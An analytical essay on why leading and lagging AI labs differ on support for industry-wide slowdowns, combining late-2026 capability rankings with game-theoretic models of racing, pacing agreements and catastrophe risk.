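# Why leaders and laggards in a technology race differ on support for slowdowns

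## Who is ahead in AI, and what counts as a slowdown

In September 2026 the heads of several leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, called for the industry to slow down together (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia rejected the idea. Huang argued that a company that finds its product unsafe should stop and fix it, but that companies should otherwise "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, 2026).

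The split over a slowdown seems to follow the companies' positions in the AI race. Anthropic and OpenAI build some of the most capable AI models, while Meta has spent much of the year trying to catch up. If a company's position predicts its view, an agreement to slow down will be hard to reach, because the companies that least want one would have to sign it. Testing that pattern requires knowing who is ahead and exactly what companies would have to do in a slowdown.

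### Racers, suppliers and bystanders

Companies that train their own large AI models are called labs. The *frontier* is the most capable AI systems at a given date. A *leader* is the lab or state that has those systems, or one of a few nearly level with it. A *laggard* is a lab or state that is behind the leader and still trying to catch up. A company that never tried to build such models, or gave up, is a *bystander* whatever its opinion of the race, because it has no position in the race to gain or lose. Most banks, hospitals and governments are also bystanders.

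Nvidia is a *supplier*, a firm that sells chips, computing power or other inputs to several racers and so profits from the race as a whole. Which lab comes first makes little difference to its earnings, so Huang's refusal is poor evidence of how laggards behave, even though he and Zuckerberg took the same side in September. Some companies have both a supplier's and a laggard's reasons. Amazon, for example, rents computing power to other labs and also trains its own model, Ergo.

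### Ahead by what measure, and on what date

The usual measure of who is ahead is model capability. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, gives models the same set of tests and combines the results into its Intelligence Index. The research group Epoch AI has a similar measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on that index in November 2026, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

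A single combined score hides how a model's rank varies by subject. Lee showed in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed an older Claude model in software engineering, by 164 points to 167. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues reported in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026) that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra came first when the research firm SemiAnalysis ran recent models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law. Because the order of Anthropic and OpenAI depends on the test, it makes more sense to call both of them leaders than to pick one.

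Other measures give different rankings. The United States is far ahead of China in computing power. Bogaart and colleagues put the American share of the AI computing power delivered worldwide since 2022 at 72%, and the Chinese share at about 10%. But the two countries are only months apart in capability. Companies also rank differently by total revenue than by revenue from AI models. Meta earns far more in total than Anthropic or OpenAI, nearly all of it from advertising, but far less from selling AI models, so a rule that delayed everyone's next model would hurt its income less.

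A lab can also be far behind on safety work even when its models are nearly as capable as the leaders'. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese lab Z.ai, was only a few months behind leading American models on hacking and biology tasks. But it refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Such a lab would be much less prepared for a rule about safeguards than its capability score suggests.

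Rankings also change quickly, and Google is the clearest example. On 30 September 2026, Gemini 4 Argon returned Google to the top three labs, according to Artificial Analysis in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). It was Google's first model above its smaller "Flash" class in more than seven months. Four weeks later, Google's next model took first place outright, according to Artificial Analysis in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). By mid-November, Google had fallen to third.

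On 14 July, before any of these models came out, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis proposed a body to set standards for frontier AI (Axios, *AI's manifesto war*). Google's models came closer to the frontier in October than at any time since February, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), so Google was further behind when Hassabis made his proposal. The proposal therefore shouldn't be counted as a front-runner's, because what matters is where a lab stood when it took its position.

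Even that has a weakness, because a lab knows about models that outsiders have not seen. In August, Zuckerberg said in an interview that Meta was "very close to having substantially stronger models" (Heath, *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto*, 2026). Hassabis may have had similar expectations in July. A lab's forecast of its own position could affect its decisions more than its public rank does, and outsiders can seldom check that forecast.

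### The order in late 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the leaders at the end of 2026. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second as of 17 November. Google's Gemini 4 Neon entered in third place a day later with 61 points, one more than Google's previous model, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

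Meta is harder to place than its reputation suggests. On 2 September, two weeks before Zuckerberg rejected a slowdown, its Muse Spark 1.3 ranked third on the Intelligence Index, behind two Claude models, though only Meta's partners could use that version (24/7 Wall St., *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall*, 2026). In October, its largest model, Muse Wonder Full, scored above GPT-6 Astra and below only Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026), but the outlet is minor and the report may be wrong.

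*Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) lists the smaller Muse Wonder at 44 points in November, 17 below Google's best. Artificial Analysis revised its index during the autumn, so ranks from before and after the change are more comparable than scores. According to Heath, the prevailing view in August was that Meta was still chasing Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta could fairly be called a laggard in September, but it was within reach of the leaders, so any argument that relies on it as the typical trailing lab is open to doubt.

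Elon Musk's xAI, which Artificial Analysis lists as SpaceXAI, by contrast lost ground. In August its Grok 4.6 matched the score of OpenAI's best model at the time and was two points behind Anthropic's, according to Artificial Analysis's *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026). By mid-November it could rank no higher than fourth, because the three leaders held the top three places. Whether a company counts as a laggard again depends on the task. Artificial Analysis reported that on a test of long office assignments in October, Grok 4.7, Muse Wonder and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro all beat the Google model that had just taken first place overall.

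### How far behind the open-weight models are

Much of the worry about a slowdown concerns *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures their lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched or exceeded an open-weight model's score on a common scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. The lag grows until a better open-weight model appears, and by 3 December it was 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

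These gaps are small and have stayed in the same range for some time. At release, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025. But the measure gives the time since the frontier passed the laggard's level, not the time the laggard needs to reach the present frontier, where Claude Fable 5.2 stood at 368. It also leaves out anything the closed labs have built but not released, as Raschka pointed out, so the true gap may be wider. And because it covers only open-weight models, it is an imperfect measure of China's overall position.

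Other estimates are slightly longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an average lag of four months over the first part of 2026. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, instead compared the length of tasks that models can complete, and estimated a lag of about 4.4 months in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open-weight model in that field, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, performed about as well in October 2026 as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested slightly older models and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The two ranges overlap, and may differ because of the models and tests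 chosen. A lab can therefore be three months behind in general and half a year behind in the skill that most alarms a government.

### Four kinds of rule

A *slowdown* is any measure that makes AI capabilities advance more slowly than they otherwise would. Altman, for example, has said that pacing AI does not mean stopping it, and that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", ABC News reported. The definition is deliberately broad and covers rules that slow progress in quite different ways.

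A *freeze*, such as an order to halt all training of new models, stops every racer at its current position. Amodei does not favour an all-out halt, but he discussed one as a hypothetical in September and said companies would still have plenty to do, since he estimated that they use only 5% or 10% of the value the technology could already provide.

A *ceiling* forbids systems above a set capability and leaves competitors below it free to advance. The best-known example is the open letter of March 2023, signed by Musk and others, which asked labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, as Axios reported in *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023). Though commonly called a pause, which suggests a freeze, the proposal would have let a lab with a weaker model keep training until it matched GPT-4.

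A *speed limit* lets every racer advance, but only up to a set speed. No such limit on AI development is in force. The closest thing to a request for one is "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 letter in which more than a thousand employees of leading labs asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter doesn't specify a speed. Notebookcheck stressed that the signatories wanted to prepare a way to slow labs worldwide, and to verify that they had slowed, in case AI systems begin to do AI research by themselves.

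Finally, a *safety standard* is a duty to test, audit or obtain a licence, which takes time and money but doesn't set the pace of development. Hassabis proposed that labs share each new model with a standards body 30 days before launch. His plan also says the labs could coordinate a slowdown if major risks came to light, Semafor reported. A company might well accept the routine testing but fight the emergency slowdown, even though both are in the same plan.

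All four rules bind every racer, at least on paper. Export controls on chips do not, so they belong in a separate category. In July, Amodei asked for mandatory safety testing, which would have bound his own company. He also asked for tighter controls on the chips that help China build powerful open-weight models, which would have slowed only his company's rivals.

A *pacing arrangement* is an agreement among labs or states to slow down together. A lab that slows down alone risks losing ground to less cautious competitors, and experts in Fortune (2026) explained the employees' appeal to government this way.

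Given this variety, readers learn very little from the statement that a company "supports regulation." At a closed meeting in the US Senate in September 2023, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer asked whether the government needed to regulate AI, and every executive present raised a hand. Many industry warnings about stifled innovation followed (Fortune, 2023). By July 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had moved closer to agreement on outside testing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that "everyone at the frontier of AI agrees" on it, a remark Axios quoted in *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Agreement on this safety standard does not commit anyone to a speed limit, let alone a freeze.

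There are two competing explanations for why leaders would want any of these rules. One is that they seek rules that protect their lead. This would be a form of *regulatory capture*, in which rules or regulators come to serve the regulated firms at the public's expense. The other is that people at the leading labs sincerely fear what they are building and so ask for a slower pace. Axios's *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems act as intended, as writing in a post that he and his colleagues "earnestly believe AI could kill all humans".

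## How different rules change the gap between first and second

A lab can want a slower race out of both self-interest and fear. A simple piece of bookkeeping, which is not a finding from the economics literature, keeps the two motives apart. A racer backs a rule if:

change in competitive profit + (expected cut in the probability of catastrophe × stake) > 0

A racer's *competitive profit* is what it expects to earn given its place among its rivals, after paying the costs of the rule. Its *stake* is what it would lose in a catastrophe. Explanations based on regulatory capture rely on competitive profit, while those based on sincere concern rely on the stake.

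Suppose a laggard expects a rule to cost it $2 billion and to reduce the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point. It should back the rule only if it would lose more than $200 billion in a catastrophe. A leader that expects to gain $2 billion from the same rule should back it even if it thinks the risk is zero. These numbers are each lab's own estimates, so two labs in the same position can disagree just because one doubts that the rule would reduce the risk.

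The two terms overlap somewhat. A catastrophe would wipe out future profits, so a lab that expects to earn more also has more to lose. The condition applies only to rules that bind every racer. A lab that slows down alone reduces the risk less for the money it gives up, because its rivals carry on. A lab can therefore race at full speed and ask for a rule without contradicting itself.

### Four rules applied to the same race

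Suppose the leader is at capability level 12, the laggard is at level 9, and each gains one level a month. The laggard is three levels behind, or three months, which is about how far behind the best open-weight model was in early December.

A six-month freeze stops both labs, so the leader is still at level 12 and the laggard at level 9 when it ends. A ceiling at level 12 stops only the leader, so the laggard catches up in three months and the two stay tied until the ceiling lifts.

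A half-speed limit lets each lab gain half a level a month. The gap stays at three levels, but the laggard now needs six months to reach the leader's current level. The leader can therefore sell each new model for twice as long before the laggard matches it.

A safety standard doesn't change either lab's speed, but it can take a larger share of the laggard's revenue. If compliance costs every lab $50 million a year, a leader with $10 billion in annual revenue spends 0.5% of it on compliance, while a laggard with $500 million spends 10%.

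| Rule | Gap in levels after six months | Gap in time after six months | Whose position improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 3 | 3 months | Neither |
| Six-month freeze | 3 | 3 months | Neither |
| Ceiling at level 12 | 0 | None | Laggard |
| Half-speed limit | 3 | 6 months | Leader |
| Safety standard with a fixed cost | 3 | 3 months | Leader, through lower relative cost |

If only profit mattered, the leader should favour the speed limit and the safety standard and oppose the ceiling, and the laggard should want the reverse. The open letter of March 2023 asked for a ceiling at the level of GPT-4, so on profit alone OpenAI had the most reason to oppose it.

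The freeze looks neutral only because the two labs advance equally fast. A laggard that gained 1.5 levels a month would catch up in six months without any rule, and the freeze would delay that by another six months. A lab that expects much stronger models soon, as Meta did in August, therefore has a reason to oppose a freeze.

### Copying and secret progress

In the worked example, each lab advances on its own, but real laggards also learn from the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a following one. The follower starts six months behind and advances through its own research and by copying the leader. Copying closes about 11% of the remaining gap each month and initially accounts for 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower takes 12 months to catch up because it has less to copy as the gap narrows.

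A ceiling would therefore help some laggards much more than others. Gan calculates that a follower with as much computing power as the leader would close the same six-month gap in only 4.4 months. A well-funded lab that does its own research should like a ceiling more than a lab that mostly copies.

Copying also weakens the leader's case for a speed limit. If the rule slowed both labs' own research equally but did nothing about copying, copying at Gan's rate would halve a three-level gap in about six and a half months. A leader that wants a speed limit to protect its lead should therefore also want tight security around its research. People disagree about how long any lead would last. RAND, the American research organisation, describes one view in which rivals imitate the leader and early advantages erode, and another in which a leader in very advanced AI could keep its advantage permanently.

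A freeze has a different weakness, because computing power keeps growing while capability stands still. In Gan's example, a follower that secretly broke the freeze would need 12 months to reach the leader at the start but only 5.74 months after two years, so the leader would have less time to notice and respond. Closer monitoring could still deter cheating, but eventually it would cost more than a country gains from the agreement. With Gan's assumed payoffs, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. More monitoring is also needed when the rivals are closer. A follower with as much computing power as the leader takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring to deter.

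Companies can also hide progress, at least until they release a new model. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) calculates how much a firm could gain by cheating during this delay. If the agreed pace is half of full speed and rivals see new models six months late, a firm that secretly races gains three months of full-speed progress before anyone can react.

In the worked example, a firm that cheats gains three levels. A cheating leader would double its lead from three levels to six, while a cheating laggard would catch up with the leader at level 15. Each side therefore has a reason to distrust a speed limit, even one with terms that suit it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay in detecting cheating by letting outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, track their unreleased models.

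### Why labs race faster than they would together

The worked example takes the labs' speed as given. A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), examines why labs choose that speed. The model follows three identical labs through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Another 5% always goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

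Danger comes both from using powerful models and from training stronger ones. A year of safety research at the normal rate reduces both dangers at every later stage to about 36% of what they would otherwise be. Slowing the race therefore allows more safety research before each stage, but it also lengthens the time spent at each stage.

Two forces push a lab to go faster than the labs as a group would like. The first is competition for a commercial prize, since each month of head start improves a lab's odds. A lab one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one third if all three are level. If all three finished a month earlier, nobody's odds would change, so the group would gain nothing in this contest from the extra speed. The second is that a catastrophe would hurt every lab, but each lab counts only its own share of the danger that its speed adds. Economists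 call the harm that falls on others an externality.

The two forces multiply. Arriving a month sooner is worth 0.25% to a lab because money now is better than money later, and another 2.5% because it improves the lab's odds of winning the prize, for a total of 2.75%. Because the lab counts only a third of the danger it creates, it will accept three times that much danger, or about 8.3%, before it agrees to wait a month. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, the labs would accept only 0.25%.

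Gan then calculates how long the takeoff period would last, and how likely a catastrophe would be, under different conditions.

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
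| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Removing the contest alone lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction the common rule achieves. This share depends on which change is made first. If labs first had to count all of the danger they create, the probability would fall to 33%, and removing the contest would then account for only 39% of the reduction. The average of the two shares is 65%.

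The 18 months, the 75% probability and the choice of three companies are assumptions that Gan took from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal for domestic regulation. Gan also assumed that computing power doubles every six months and that the prize makes up half of the industry's final value. Gan then set the strength of the contest at whatever value makes racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to explain such a fast race, and what a common rule would then change, but it can't show that competition is that strong.

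The calibration also fails in plausible cases. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no contest strength makes the labs settle on the assumed speed. Gan notes that the median forecasts from the AI Futures Project's own model range from 9 to 18 months, so the calibration fails for part of that range. It also fails if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, and surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%. Those estimates aren't conditional on a full-speed takeoff, so the right number for the model should be higher, but it may not be much higher.

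With a 25% probability instead of 75%, a common rule still reduces the danger, but only from 25% to about 4%, and the contest accounts for a smaller share of the difference, averaging 44%. When the takeoff period is short and Gan keeps the contest at its original strength, the labs race even faster than assumed. The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than its size. The 69-month figure deserves particular caution because labs in the model earn nothing from customers along the way, and a rule that leaves only 0.06% of computing power for capability research is close to a freeze.

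### One careful lab, more labs and open research

Gan's model also shows why a lab that wants to slow down might prefer a rule to acting alone. If one of the three labs cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same limit achieves when it binds all three labs.

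Safety standards reduce risk more than that, but they don't slow the race. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the labs would put all the rest into capability, and the probability of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%. The White House Accord of September 2026 calls for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so in Gan's model it wouldn't slow the race either.

More competitors make each lab race harder, at least if the industry's total danger stays the same as labs join. If each new lab adds its own danger, individual labs may slow down a little, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated.

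Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of tasks, and divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry spends more of them on speed, which makes the race faster and more dangerous.

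In their model, there is also a critical number of firms above which firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has become a losing bet on average. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's school of public policy, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well stay in the race and hope to win. Bueno de Mesquita added that firms may support common rules because they relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety.

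A rule can raise a lab's profit by holding back its rivals or by ending a race that is bad for everyone in it. Only holding back rivals would be regulatory capture. But if fewer labs make for a safer race, a rule that drives out the smallest labs could both reduce the danger and enrich the leaders. The safety argument for the rule would then be correct, even though the companies making it would profit from the rule.

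The two models differ on how rivals respond when one firm moves more cautiously. The Harris article reports that competitors should slow down if one company can convincingly commit to more caution. In Gan's model, when one of three nearly level labs slows down slightly, the others slow down too if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would have anyway, and speed up if it is worth less. Gan's main example is exactly at that threshold, so it doesn't show which response to expect.

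*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competing firms may delay releasing AI so that they can learn from their rivals' experiments at no cost. This gives a laggard a reason to go slowly even without a rule.

In Gan's model, the race would also slow if every lab published its capability findings immediately. No lab could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each lab's research would bring its own success forward by only a third as much as before. As under a common rule, the lab would then weigh a third of the danger against a third of the benefit, and it would slow to the same pace. In practice, labs release findings late and keep some private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish. Full publication would also erase the leader's advantage, so on profit alone laggards should welcome it and leaders should resist it. Releasing an open-weight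 model is a much weaker step, because it usually reveals a finished product and only part of the research behind it.

### When two firms can hold back without a rule

Self-interest alone can sometimes keep firms from racing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that can each develop at any speed from zero to full. Safety research and institutions improve at a steady rate, and the level of capability they can handle at a given time is the safety threshold. Once the more capable firm crosses it, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good.

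If that risk is low, the firms can't sustain a slow pace starting from a tie at the threshold, because either one gains by racing. If it is high, racing forever is not stable, and the firms can hold themselves to the pace of safety progress. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and pacing are stable, and which one happens depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

The boundaries depend on three numbers: the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed (g), how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profit (α), and how strongly its rival's progress lowers it (β). Pacing becomes possible when the risk reaches (1 − g) × (α − β), and racing stops being stable when the risk exceeds (1 − g) × α. If g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

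Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a risk of 0.9, where the leader has a small lead. If the rival will race regardless, the leader earns about 1.5% less by pausing to let it catch up than by racing from the start. If the rival will slow down once it catches up, the leader earns more by pausing. A leader could therefore be right to refuse to slow down, even though both firms would prefer the slower outcome. Faster safety progress and more patient firms make pacing easier to sustain.

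Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), covers firms that can't restart once they stop. It finds that when the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. If each can see at once that the other has stopped, both stop at a finite level of capability. If they find out late, each would rather stop second, and if they find out very late, they may race until disaster. Fast enough detection solves this. But when a firm suspects that its rival may never stop, a small increase in detection speed can make things worse, because the firm loses less by waiting for confirmation.

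*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a shared catastrophe cancels out when racers decide how soon to deploy, because it appears in every racer's calculation. If so, a worse catastrophe would not slow the race. Fudenberg and Koh seem to reach a different result because one racer can change the risk in their models. The most capable firm sets the level of danger, so it can reduce the danger by waiting. A racer that expects someone else to create the same danger anyway has no such reason to wait. This is a further argument for rules that bind everyone, since they let each racer affect a risk it could not change alone.

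### What changes when the rivals are unequal

Gan applies the payoff formula only to three identical labs, but it also works for unequal ones, so it can be used to compare leaders and laggards. If one lab is a year ahead of the other two, arriving a month sooner is worth about 2.1% to the leader and 2.3% to each laggard, through better odds of winning the prize. When all three are level, it is worth 2.5% to each. Laggards therefore have slightly more reason to hurry than the leader, and level rivals have the most.

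A lab's position matters more for which rule it prefers. In the worked example, with two labs and Gan's contest strength, a three-month lead gives the leader a 56% chance of winning the prize. A half-speed limit that lasted until both labs finished would raise this to 61%, and a ceiling that let the laggard catch up would lower it to 50%. If the prize were worth $100 billion, either rule would shift roughly $5.5 billion in expected winnings from one lab to the other. A laggard that expected the speed limit to cut the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point would support it only if it stood to lose at least about $550 billion in a catastrophe. These amounts are illustrative, because nobody has measured how much a head start in AI is worth.

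Fudenberg and Koh allow one firm to be ahead of the other. In the outcome where firms hold back, the laggard races until it draws level while the leader waits. The leader in effect accepts a limit on its progress and gives up its lead. A bigger lead makes it less willing to do this, and if safety has fallen too far behind, it never stops racing.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It models two states that each choose either to race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or to pause. Each state has its own threshold for how bad a catastrophe must be before pausing is worthwhile. In one set of cases, the leading state pauses because it is afraid and likely to win anyway, while the trailing state races because it sees a chance to overtake. This matches the pattern of leaders who ask for a slowdown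 and laggards who refuse. Similarly, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. The thresholds in the two-state model depend on payoffs chosen by its seven authors, two of whom belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe.

The two models differ in what the leader loses by slowing down. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state far enough ahead can pause and still expect to win, but in Fudenberg and Koh's, a leader that waits loses its whole advantage. The same company could therefore support a speed limit but refuse to pause alone, and fear catastrophe just as sincerely in both cases.

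Roussel and colleagues also find that states are most likely to race when they are nearly level, and Gan's formula suggests the same for labs. If these models are right, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were under the most pressure to race each other even as their heads called for a common slowdown.

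## Why being behind makes risk more attractive

In Gan's model, a lab chooses only how fast to go, and a laggard has slightly more reason to hurry than the leader. Real labs also choose how much risk to take, for example by betting on an untested method or skipping safety tests. A lab's position in the race affects that choice much more, because a lab that will probably lose anyway has little to lose if its gamble fails.

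In the earlier race, the leader is at level 12, the laggard is at level 9 and each gains a level a month. In this version, whoever is ahead after six months wins $100 billion. If both labs work carefully, they finish at levels 18 and 15, and the laggard gets nothing. Each lab can instead take a shortcut, which has a 25% chance of producing ten levels of progress in six months. If the shortcut fails, the lab that took it makes no progress and suffers $20 billion of damage.

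The shortcut gives the laggard a 25% chance of reaching level 19 and winning. Its expected gain is $25 billion in winnings minus $15 billion in damage, or $10 billion, so it should gamble even though careful work would produce more progress on average. The leader is certain to get $100 billion from careful work but would expect only $10 billion from the same shortcut. Even if the leader knows that the laggard is gambling, the leader's expected payoff is $75 billion from careful work and about $66 billion from also taking the shortcut.

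A ban on the shortcut would therefore be worth $25 billion to the leader and cost the laggard $10 billion. Under the condition for backing a rule, the leader should want the ban even if it has no fear of catastrophe, while the laggard should want it only if it fears catastrophe enough to give up $10 billion.

### Careful leaders and bold laggards

Economists studied this choice in research races long before the AI race. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, modelled an endless race in which each firm picks a method with either steady or more variable results. Under certain conditions, the leader picks the steady method and the laggard picks the variable one. Anderson and Cabral (2004), in *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, isolated the effect by letting two players change how much their relative position fluctuates but not which way it drifts on average. Patient players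 took risks when they were far enough behind and played it safe when they were far enough ahead.

A small lead may not make the leader careful. Anderson and Cabral also give a condition under which both players take risks while neither is far ahead, so one of them soon pulls away. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have swapped places several times this year, so their race is closer to this case than to one with a clear leader.

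A laggard can also gamble by doing something different from the leader. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) models two firms with fixed research budgets that choose between two lines of research. If both choose the same line, they succeed or fail together and the gap stays the same. The leader therefore wants to copy the laggard, much as the leading boat in a two-boat race shadows the boat behind. The laggard wants to choose a different line, even if it is slightly less promising. This widens the gap on average, but it preserves the laggard's chance of overtaking the leader.

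The result doesn't hold if one line of research is much better, because both firms then take it. Cabral also suspected that the best strategy would be more complicated with more than two racers. More importantly, "risk" in all three papers means uncertainty about a firm's own progress. A lab that bets on an unusual model design takes that kind of risk without endangering anyone else. Whether laggards are also more dangerous depends on how racers trade speed against safety.

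### When a close rival makes the leader reckless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of the trade-off between safety and speed. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

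A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team's payoff is 1 minus its *enmity*, which measures how much it minds losing to that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 0.5 and the leader is 0.3 ahead, the leader's safety is 0.6. The second team could win only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, which would give it slightly less than a 30% chance of an outcome worth 1. Letting the leader win gives it a 60% chance of an outcome worth 0.5, for an expected value of 0.3. The second team therefore has no reason to undercut the leader, but it would have one if the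 leader were any more careful.

So the leader runs a 40% risk of disaster to keep its rival from gambling. If its lead were only 0.1, it would run an 80% risk. The laggard never gambles in this version of the model, but the leader takes these risks because the laggard might.

Weak teams take more risks when each team knows only its own capability. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each team sets its safety at half its capability, so a team at 0.5 is three times as likely to cause a disaster if it wins as a team at 1.5. But the more capable team still wins, so a weak team's risk-taking matters only when every team is weak.

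With an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

In the model, less enmity between teams always reduces the danger, and adding teams usually increases it. But extra teams can make the race safer when skill matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team.

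The finding about information is more doubtful. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that public knowledge of capabilities is usually less risky than private knowledge. States compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they discover they are close. Both papers therefore find a narrow gap dangerous.

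### When catching up makes the laggard safer

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) reaches a different conclusion about narrow gaps. In its model, two states race to use a new technology that would give one of them a decisive advantage. Each state's knowledge grows by chance through three levels. At any time, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker but safer version, or wait. A disaster reduces each state's utility by 1, and losing the race reduces the loser's utility by an amount called its enmity, which is always less than 1.

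The danger depends on how well a state understands what it deploys. In one example, a state that deploys the most powerful version it can build has an 11% chance of causing a disaster. If it learns more before deploying an equally powerful version, the chance is 1%. A laggard that catches up can therefore get the same performance at much lower risk, so helping it catch up can make the race safer.

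This happens only if the laggard would otherwise have gambled. Stafford and colleagues compare the states to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are level have a fair chance of winning honestly, and those far behind give up. A runner who is somewhat behind can still win, but only by cutting a corner. A laggard is therefore dangerous when it badly wants to win and its technology is good enough to give it a real chance.

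The result depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that deploying the laggard's basic technology ends the race, whether in victory or disaster. If this product is at most twice the risk of the cautious version, 0.02 in the example, neither state deploys anything until it is completely safe. Between that threshold and a second, higher one, a tie is more dangerous than a gap, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Above the second threshold, a gap is more dangerous. The result holds under particular conditions, including that the cautious version is safe enough, but the pattern also appeared in many numerical tests outside those conditions.

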